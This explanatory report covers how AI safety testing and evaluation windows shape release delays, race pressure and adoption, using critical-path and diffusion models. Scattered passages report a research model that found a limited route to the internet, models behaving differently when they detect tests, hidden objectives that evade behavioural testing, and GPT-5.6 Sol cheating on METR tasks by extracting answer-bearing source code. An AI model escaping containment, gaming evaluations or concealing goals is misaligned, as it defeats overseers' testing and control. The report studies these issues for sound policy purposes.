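# How the time taken to verify safety shapes AI diffusion and competitive pressure

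## What does checking an AI system for safety involve, and when does it cause delay?

In AI safety, assurance means producing evidence, through testing, audits, proofs or monitoring, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers do most of this work, and outside evaluators, governments and customers do some. Assurance delay is how much later a system is released or used because of this checking.

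When a developer delays a release for more testing, people who would benefit from the system have to wait for it, and the developer risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned of the risk to market share in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts. Few studies follow the whole chain from checking to delay to rivalry. Most of the evidence comes from economic models, from industries such as medicines and aviation, and from what AI companies publish about themselves. The results of economic models are not observations of how companies behave.

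### From the end of training to routine use

An AI model is a trained network, and an AI system is the product built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers of large general-purpose models alternate between refining and testing a model late in training until it meets their specification, so some checking is finished by the time training ends.

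A safety check can first delay a model when it moves into internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, often before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The model works in an isolated environment during research, but in internal deployment it can access the internet, the staff's chat messages and the company's source code. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves.

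Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar gate. It introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting the model act as an agent more widely inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The review has its own heading in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results.

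*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal deployment then runs for weeks or months. Some models are never released, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also describes. This makes delay harder to measure, because the developer is already using the model while the public waits, perhaps to build the next one. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research because doing so could help competitors. A long gap between training and release is therefore only weak evidence of slow checking, since the company may have had other reasons to wait.

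The next step is pre-release testing, in which a developer, an outside evaluator or a government checks the model before the public gets it. The evaluation window is the number of days evaluators have access to the model before its release. The test results can affect the release date more than the time testing takes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' policies. Nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which called for stronger safeguards. Any further delay after that finding came from building those safeguards.

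A worrying result can also lead a developer to restrict who gets a model instead of delaying its release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it more widely. It released its next model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities, according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026). The length of the delay can therefore differ between customers, from none at all to indefinite, which a single release date doesn't show.

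An individual can open an AI app the day it is released, but a hospital usually has to wait for adopter checks. These are the checks that a hospital, bank or agency, or its regulator, makes before the organisation uses a released system. A hospital might want to know how the system performs on its own patients' records and where those records go. It may also have to repeat the checks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so the version the adopter approved may not be the one it is running a few months later.

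Only after these steps does the system reach routine use, where monitoring takes over.

### What the checks can show

The main forms of assurance answer different questions, and a developer will normally use several of them on one model.

| Form | What people do | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Set the model tasks and score its answers | The model could not do these tasks with this much help |
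| Red-teaming | Attack the system as an adversary would | These attackers, with this access, found no way through |
| Audit | Formally review a system or the company behind it | The system or company met a stated standard at the time |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting | The conclusion holds if the evidence and the reasoning hold |
| Formal proof | Derive a property mathematically from a description of the system | The property holds in every case that the description covers |
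| Monitoring after release | Watch real use for misuse and failures | How often detectable failures occur among actual users |

A safety case has three layers, which Lee and colleagues call claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence is a set of failed attempts. The argument has to explain why failure on those attempts means failure in general, and critics usually attack this part. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long built safety cases for machines that follow a specification, but a large AI model has no full specification, and its developers discover what it can do after training. This also limits the role of formal proof, which needs an exact statement of what the system should do. Formal proof suits the ordinary software around a model better than the model's behaviour as a whole.

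Test power, written β, is the probability that a test detects an unsafe system. If β is 0.8, one unsafe system in five passes. Power is separate from duration, so a short test can be more powerful than a long one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests. This behavior lowers β without changing how long the test takes.

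One remedy is to make the test look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer simulates conversations with the new model, searches them for new kinds of misbehaviour, and predicts how often each kind will occur after release. The developer then repeats the measurement on real traffic. Unlike most tests, this lets the developer check how accurate its pre-release predictions were, which is useful beyond the single model.

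### When a check costs time

A check delays a release only if it lies on the critical path. The term comes from project management and means the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. Suppose that after training, engineers need 30 days to build the product and set up the servers (the numbers here are invented). Safety tests that take 20 days and run alongside cost no time. Tests that take 45 days delay the release by 15. With *c* for the length of the tests and *s* for the length of the other work, the delay is

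max(0, *c* − *s*).

Shortening the tests therefore doesn't always bring the release forward by the same amount. Cutting them from 45 days to 20 saves 25 days of testing but brings the release forward by only 15, and cutting them further, from 20 days to 5, doesn't change the release date.

That holds when the model passes. Suppose one model in five has a fault that takes 40 days to repair and retest. With 45-day tests, the average delay rises from 15 days to 23. With 20-day tests, it is 6 days, all from the faulty models, whose repairs can start while engineers are still working on the product. Faster tests don't remove the need for those repairs.

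Companies can also keep checks from delaying a release by starting them sooner. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes doing most risk work before the final training run begins, partly to avoid the commercial pressure that precedes a release deadline. The paper accepts that companies would still need to check forecasts of a model's abilities against measurements taken during training. Several companies already spread their checks out. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft's policy has a first screening during the main training run, another after it and another before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise allows for risk assessment during development and after deployment. Outside evaluators could also spread out their checks if they had earlier access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations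 would assess its models and safeguards from within the company, where they need not wait for a finished model.

Legal duties also differ in whether they cause delay. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. Publishing a summary need not delay the release. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, which can delay the release.

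Running a check in parallel can still cause delay, because tests and monitoring use the same chips and often the same staff as development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the added computing load of OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development. If the company is short of chips, a parallel check slows the critical path.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argued that nobody can fully foresee before deployment how a model will behave in a complex setting. It therefore includes evaluation after deployment, with small early deployments as one source of evidence. Checks after release don't delay a model that is already out, but monitoring can stop work on later models. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitors caught a research model that had found a limited route to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation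 of its most capable models until 1 October, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

A few days before the halt ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Under such a rule, any delay in the safety work would delay training itself. This is a form of pacing, which means limiting the growth of capability to the speed at which safety knowledge and safeguards advance.

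### Who bears the delay

How a delay affects the public and the companies depends on how a technology spreads. If 10,000 households in a town will eventually order dinner through a phone app, the adoption curve shows the share of them that have started over time. It typically rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and reaching a given level of use. If 5,000 households are ordering two years after the first app launches, the lag to the halfway mark is two years.

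Now suppose two companies are preparing an app. The one that opens first signs up households that save their card details and never bother to switch. That lasting gain in market share is its first-mover advantage. Race pressure is the extra private gain from developing or releasing sooner that exists only because a rival might do so first. Suppose opening a month early would earn a company $20,000 if it had no rival. With a rival about to open, the same month is worth $70,000, because the company also wins households that the rival would otherwise have kept. The race pressure is the difference, $50,000. It would be close to zero if households switched apps freely.

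Suppose next that inspecting the restaurants' kitchens takes four weeks. If both companies inspect, the delay is common. Every household gets its deliveries and their benefits four weeks later, which moves the whole adoption curve to the right, and neither company gains on the other. If only one company inspects, the delay is one-sided. Households can still order from the other app on the original date, so the town hardly waits, but the careful company loses customers and the dinners come from uninspected kitchens.

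People often confuse these two effects. A company that loses a large share of its market to a faster rival has suffered a real loss, but most of that loss is the rival's gain, so it is a poor measure of how much checking harms society. A short wait may also do the public very little harm and still ruin the one company that observes it. Many real cases involve both effects. For example, if one company's checks take three weeks and the other's take five, the first three weeks of delay are common to both companies and the last two affect only the slower one.

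Even if a rule delays public release equally for every developer, each can keep using its model internally unless the rule also covers internal use.

### Two hypotheses about faster checking

If safety checks took less time and caught just as much, the competition between developers might ease. A careful company would fall less far behind its rivals, so it would have less reason to skip a test, and a company that had been skipping tests could start running them with less delay. The public would get checked systems sooner. If this hypothesis is right, slow checks add to the danger by putting careful companies at a disadvantage.

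The rival hypothesis is that companies would use the saved days to release earlier, because each would expect the others to do the same. Powerful systems would then reach hospitals and banks before anyone had learned much about how the previous ones fail. Confidence in quick tests might also encourage developers to build and release riskier systems, an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has been made safer. If the quick tests had a lower β than the slow ones, more unsafe systems would also pass.

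Both hypotheses predict earlier releases, but they differ on whether companies use the time saved to run tests they used to leave out or to start sooner on the next model.

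## How long does it take to show that an AI system is safe enough?

Whether faster checking is a good idea depends partly on why checking takes as long as it does. Some harms take a long time to check for because the rarer a harm is, the more trials a tester needs to rule it out. Checking frontier AI models takes time mostly because evaluators have to build tests, get them working and interpret the results. They often have only days or weeks to do this.

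### Why rare harms are slow to rule out

Suppose a system fails with probability *r* each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures wants to know whether that was luck. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means running enough trials that a system with failure rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

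(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is almost exactly −*r*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*r*

Showing with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a fault, and showing that it occurs less than once in a million takes about 3 million. The 95% describes how reliable the test is and doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

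Stopping a test early lets more unsafe systems pass. If "unsafe" means having a failure rate of *r*, the same formula gives the test power β, the chance that *n* trials catch an unsafe system, as 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 3/*r* trials, β is 95%. With a third as many, it is 63%, so the share of unsafe systems that pass rises from 5% to 37%. If the system fails once during the trials, the tester needs about 4.7/*r* trials in total, instead of 3/*r*, to support the same claim.

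*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For that rate, the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

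The time needed depends heavily on the level of confidence required and the type of harm measured. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles. At 99% confidence, it would be more than 420 million. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for 95% confidence. The same 100 cars could cover that in about two months.

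The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound, because it assumes the cars kill no one during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That precision requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, observing 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove this kind of safety before release by test-driving alone, and would need other methods.

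### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July and could drive another 275 million in about 16 months.

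That doesn't complete the proof that Kalra and Paddock described. The zero-failure rule requires miles driven without a death, but Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. This is good evidence that the cars reduce serious harm where they operate, but it doesn't establish a separate death rate.

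The national death rate is also a poor comparison. The figure of 1.09 covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) noted. Waymo advises against using a national average and compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas.

The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes while the miles are being driven. A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls such assumptions "normally wrong". For example, Waymo announced in July 2026 that it had begun driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, autonomously with a specialist on board. Someone has to judge how much of the older cars' record applies to it.

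The mailing-list post also makes an objection that works in the opposite direction. Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if testers knew only its mileage, but engineers have design reviews and other safety evidence before it drives anywhere. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to what they could already claim. Good earlier evidence can reduce the miles needed, but how much depends on how far people trust it.

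Waymo similarly uses a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough before release, then checks that decision against the crash record. Most of the evidence about rare crashes therefore comes from cars already in service. If regulators had demanded 275 million miles without a death before Waymo carried its first paying passenger, the company would have had to pay for years of driving without fares. Letting the cars operate sooner produced the evidence faster, but it also exposed the public to whatever risk remained.

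### Why more trials are not enough for AI models

An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once more cheaply than a car company can run many cars. If a developer can run 100,000 test conversations an hour (an invented figure), it can finish 3 million in 30 hours. So for many faults, the number of trials isn't what makes evaluation slow.

The 3/*r* formula works only if the trials resemble real use and the tester notices every failure. If an automated grader detects only half of the dangerous answers, the tester needs 6/*r* clean trials instead. Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem, because an attacker keeps trying until something works rather than picking questions at random. A low failure rate in ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will resist attack.

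This kind of test may fail to detect some properties however long it runs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. Its failure rate is zero during the test and a higher one afterwards, so more trials would not reveal the objective. This is a position paper, and its claim is limited to severe risks such as hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as demographic bias or whether a model has a particular ability.

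To remedy this, they propose giving evaluators access to the inside of the model. They cite experiments in which simple detectors, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent evaluators generally don't have the access needed to run such detectors, and they wouldn't gain it from a longer evaluation.

Even measuring what a model can do can require a lot of interpretation. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with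 a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

Rerunning the tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR would have needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and people need time to write those.

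### What evaluators can do in days and in weeks

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes what outside evaluators can do with different amounts of time. It assumes constant staffing, so a longer window means more hours of expert work.

In a short evaluation, lasting up to about three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompts and attacks and run public benchmarks. This tends to expose the obvious weaknesses and gives a rough idea of the model's abilities. Evaluators usually don't have time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build the software a model needs to work as an agent, or repeat runs that went wrong. A low score is then hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask.

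When evaluators have less than a week, they depend even more on tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few months later, Apollo had only a short time with Claude Opus 4.6 and decided not to give a formal assessment. It expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop, according to the system card that the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

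With 20 business days or more, evaluators can write tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them often enough to get steadier results. Charnock and colleagues expect this to uncover more hidden abilities. The longer evaluation also takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so after four weeks the evaluators may have tested something rather different from what the public gets.

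Better access to a model can partly make up for having less time to evaluate it. Evaluators who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word need fewer sample answers to estimate how often it would say something dangerous. But access is less useful when time is short. If a developer hands over hundreds of pages about how it built the model, evaluators who have three days to read them will get little use out of them.

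These descriptions come from published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. Charnock and colleagues did not run an experiment comparing similar teams given either one week or four weeks with the same model. It is reasonable to expect β to rise with more time, but their paper can't show by how much.

### The European Union's 20 business days

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models, calls for evaluation teams to have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" (about four weeks) as an example of a period that suits most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The provision covers both a company's own evaluators and outside ones.

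This is weaker than a fixed minimum because a company could argue that a familiar test on a familiar risk needs less time. The code is also voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code also has two exceptions to the use of outside evaluators. One applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code came out. The company must not foresee the new model causing the risk in question in a materially different way. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that the company could expect to raise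 the risk materially. A major new frontier model is unlikely to meet these conditions, but a cheaper or smaller version of an existing one might.

The other exception applies when a company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, separate from the 20 business days for testing. The company can then proceed, but it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

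As with any other check, a window of 20 business days delays the release only if it lies on the critical path.

### How long evaluators actually get

Developers don't always publish evaluation windows. The table below draws mainly on miclchen, who used an AI model to collect quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports and then spot-checked them. It also includes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and an entry for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

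| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None | None | Ticong |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning | METR |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated | miclchen |
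| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not stated | miclchen |
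| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Early snapshot | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | First checkpoint on 10 July | miclchen |

Most of the stated windows are well below 20 business days. GPT-5 comes closest, with METR receiving its first checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before the release, although it is unclear whether the access lasted until release day. The evaluation itself took three weeks. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

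The sample is too small and incomplete to show whether testing windows have shrunk, as some reports claim, because it leaves out many evaluations of unpublished length. It also mixes elapsed time with working time. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, with no account of the other days. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, the system card gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR gives three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted only working days.

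Developers do much of the safety testing themselves, so a short window for outside testing doesn't mean that the whole safety check was short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. A short outside window mainly limits how much anyone without a stake in the release can confirm.

Some of the elapsed time goes to review rather than testing. METR had to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but a step like this can add days without making the test more powerful.

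Some safety questions can't be answered in a pre-release evaluation, however long it lasts. METR worries that developers who keep correcting visible misbehaviour could end up with models that are better at avoiding detection. Checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems over successive rounds of training, which METR regards as impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

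### Medical devices and government cloud services

Adopter checks often take longer than the windows in the table. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency aims to decide on nearly all applications within 90 days, but it doesn't count the days it spends waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. If those answers take 60 days, a 90-day review lasts 150 calendar days, and neither figure includes the time the manufacturer spent collecting data before it applied.

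Cloud services for US federal agencies normally go through FedRAMP, the government's shared security review. The older process relies on long written descriptions of a service's security, usually requires an agency to sponsor the application, and has commonly taken a year or more. FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks of how the service is set up and is meant to take weeks.

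The 90 days and the promised weeks are official goals, so they don't show how long a typical AI product waits. The FDA checks whether a device is safe and effective for a stated medical use. FedRAMP checks whether a service protects government data, so an agency that wants to use a chatbot to answer questions about benefits still has to find out for itself how often the answers are wrong.

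## How much do safety checks slow the adoption of AI?

A developer delays a release for safety testing once, but each hospital or agency that adopts the system may run its own checks. In a standard model of how products spread, adopters' checks can slow adoption far more than one short delay at release. It is less clear whether they do so for AI. Most European businesses that don't use AI have never considered it, and those that considered it but didn't adopt it cite a lack of expertise more often than legal or privacy concerns.

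### One hold at release, or a check by every adopter

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the model in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods such as refrigerators. *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, so 1 − *F* is the share still to come. The model gives the speed of adoption as

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *p* is the rate at which people adopt because of outside influences such as advertising and news, and *q* measures imitation. At the start nobody has the product, so only *p* matters. As *F* grows, people who haven't adopted see more of their neighbours or competitors using the product, and *qF* becomes the larger term. This produces the slow start and steep middle of a typical adoption curve.

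The average time to adoption is the area between the curve and full adoption, or the integral of 1 − *F* over time. Rearranging the equation gives (1 − *F*)d*t* = d*F*/(*p* + *qF*). Integrating the right-hand side from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 gives

mean time to adoption = (1/*q*) ln(1 + *q*/*p*)

If *p* is 0.03 a year and *q* is 0.38, the mean time to adoption is 6.9 years. These values are typical of past consumer products and are not estimates for AI. With them, about 4% of eventual adopters have the product after one year, a third after five and 81% after ten.

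| Case | *p* | *q* | Mean time to adoption | Added by checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.9 years | – |
| 30-day hold on release | 0.03 | 0.38 | 7.0 years | 0.08 years |
| Adopter checks halve *q* | 0.03 | 0.19 | 10.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Adopter checks halve *p* and *q* | 0.015 | 0.19 | 13.8 years | 6.9 years |

The 30-day hold shifts the whole adoption curve 30 days later without changing its shape. Halving *q* adds more than 40 times as much delay, because every adopter then takes longer to follow the ones before it. A 2% fall in *q* would add about as much delay as the hold.

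These figures are illustrative, and halving *q* is a fairly severe assumption. Suppose instead that each adopter spends a fixed time on its own check, and that others imitate only the organisations already using the system. Each check would then have to take about 18 months to add as much delay as halving *q*. A one-year check would add about 2.5 years to the mean adoption time. One of those years is the check itself, and the rest accumulates because each organisation starts using the system later and so influences others later. A 30-day check by every adopter would add about 12 weeks, nearly three times the effect of a 30-day hold at release.

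The delay depends on how long each adopter's check takes and whether the next adopter has to repeat it. If a hundred agencies can rely on one review, the review acts more like a single delay before release. FedRAMP's shared security review is based on this idea.

The model leaves out at least two things that matter for AI. It assumes that everyone eventually adopts, but a check may lead a hospital to reject a bad product rather than adopt it later. It also assumes that checks only slow adoption, but some organisations may adopt sooner if they can see that someone has tested the system properly, which would raise *q*.

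### How far AI has spread

About one US business in five uses AI. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026, with 20–23% of businesses expecting to use AI within six months. The share using AI reached just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

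Older figures from the same survey look much lower, partly because the question changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that spans that month will show a jump caused by the new question rather than by growth in AI use. The survey also has a low response rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 10% of the businesses contacted, or about 117,000, responded during the survey's special AI supplement.

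The share of businesses that use AI understates the share of workers whose employers use it, because large companies are more likely to adopt it. In the supplement, the 18% of businesses that used AI in some function employed 32% of workers. Individual use is higher still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a separate survey in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025.

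Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) counts people instead of firms, and estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, when it was 33.0% in the United States, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's estimates come largely from anonymised data on Windows users, which it adjusts for phone use and computer ownership. They compare countries and can't show which industries are slow to adopt AI.

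The Census survey measures AI adoption by industry. In the six months to May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, as did 33.9% in finance and insurance, according to Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026). Education and professional services also rank high, while agriculture, transport and construction trail, according to national data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by type of work, is also tilted towards work done on a computer. In its September 2025 edition, coding made up about 36% of use on the Claude app, though this figure reflects the mix of one company's users and isn't an adoption rate for any industry.

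The ranking of sectors by AI use follows how much of their work consists of text, code and data more closely than how much checking they do. Banks and insurers answer to regulators and have whole departments that review new software, yet they use AI far more than builders do. If safety checks were the main reason for differences between sectors, finance would be near the bottom. The ranking doesn't rule out that finance would have adopted AI even faster with fewer checks.

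### Coding assistants and healthcare

To show how caution slows AI adoption, people most often compare programming with medicine. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years to reach widespread use.

Adoption of coding assistants is timed from product release, whereas adoption of healthcare AI is timed from good research results, which may come before anyone has built a product. The three to five years for healthcare AI also include regulatory approval, fitting the system into clinical work and training physicians, with no separate figure for each. If approval hypothetically took one year of a four-year lag, abolishing it would still leave three years of other work.

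Bengio and colleagues take the healthcare figure from a Brookings article of March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. That article gave four reasons for slow adoption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons why AI adoption in healthcare is lagging*: the limits of the algorithms, poor access to data, regulation, and a lack of incentives to adopt. Better assurance might help with the algorithms' limits and would shorten regulatory review. It would do little for a hospital that can't get its data out of an old records system or earns nothing from using the tool.

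Estimates of AI adoption in healthcare depend heavily on how it is measured. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found that 27% of US hospitals had adopted AI based on a survey about its use in operations, 14% based on whether they employed people with AI skills, and 8% based on whether their researchers published on it. Physicians appear to be adopting AI much faster. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 66% had used it in some way, up from 38% a year earlier, but most of that use was administrative or low-risk, according to PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet*.

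Comparing tasks within health care is more useful than comparing health care with programming, because it holds the industry constant. AI that writes up consultations or prepares bills has spread through health systems ahead of AI that helps to diagnose. Fierce Healthcare's *Economic pressure, consumer behavior will push providers to speed up AI adoption* quotes the head of Abridge, a company that sells such note-taking software, describing these as "high-frequency, low-stakes use cases". This fits the idea that higher stakes slow adoption. But note-taking tools are also easier to install and save time from the first day, so lower stakes are not the only reason they spread first.

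### What organisations without AI give as their reasons

Another way to separate safety from other causes is to ask organisations why they don't use AI, as Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, did in 2025. Among firms with at least ten staff that had considered AI but weren't using it, 70% said they lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about breaching data protection rules. Only 18% said AI wasn't useful to them. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives these figures and explains who is in the sample.

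The firms that answered, which had considered AI but weren't using it, were only 11.1% of all those covered. About 20% already used AI, and the remaining 69% or so had never considered it, so they can't be waiting for a check to finish. This sets a rough limit on how much adopters' checks can slow adoption. The 54% citing legal uncertainty amount to about 6% of all firms, so removing that uncertainty would raise the share using AI from 20% to 26% at most. If every firm that had considered AI started using it, the share would reach 31%.

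The ceiling applies only to the number of firms using any AI, so it misses delays within firms that already use it, such as a bank that uses AI for marketing but is still checking whether to use it for loans. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of US businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions. Businesses use it most in sales and marketing, and least in areas such as production and distribution. Some firms may also never have considered AI because they expected too much compliance work.

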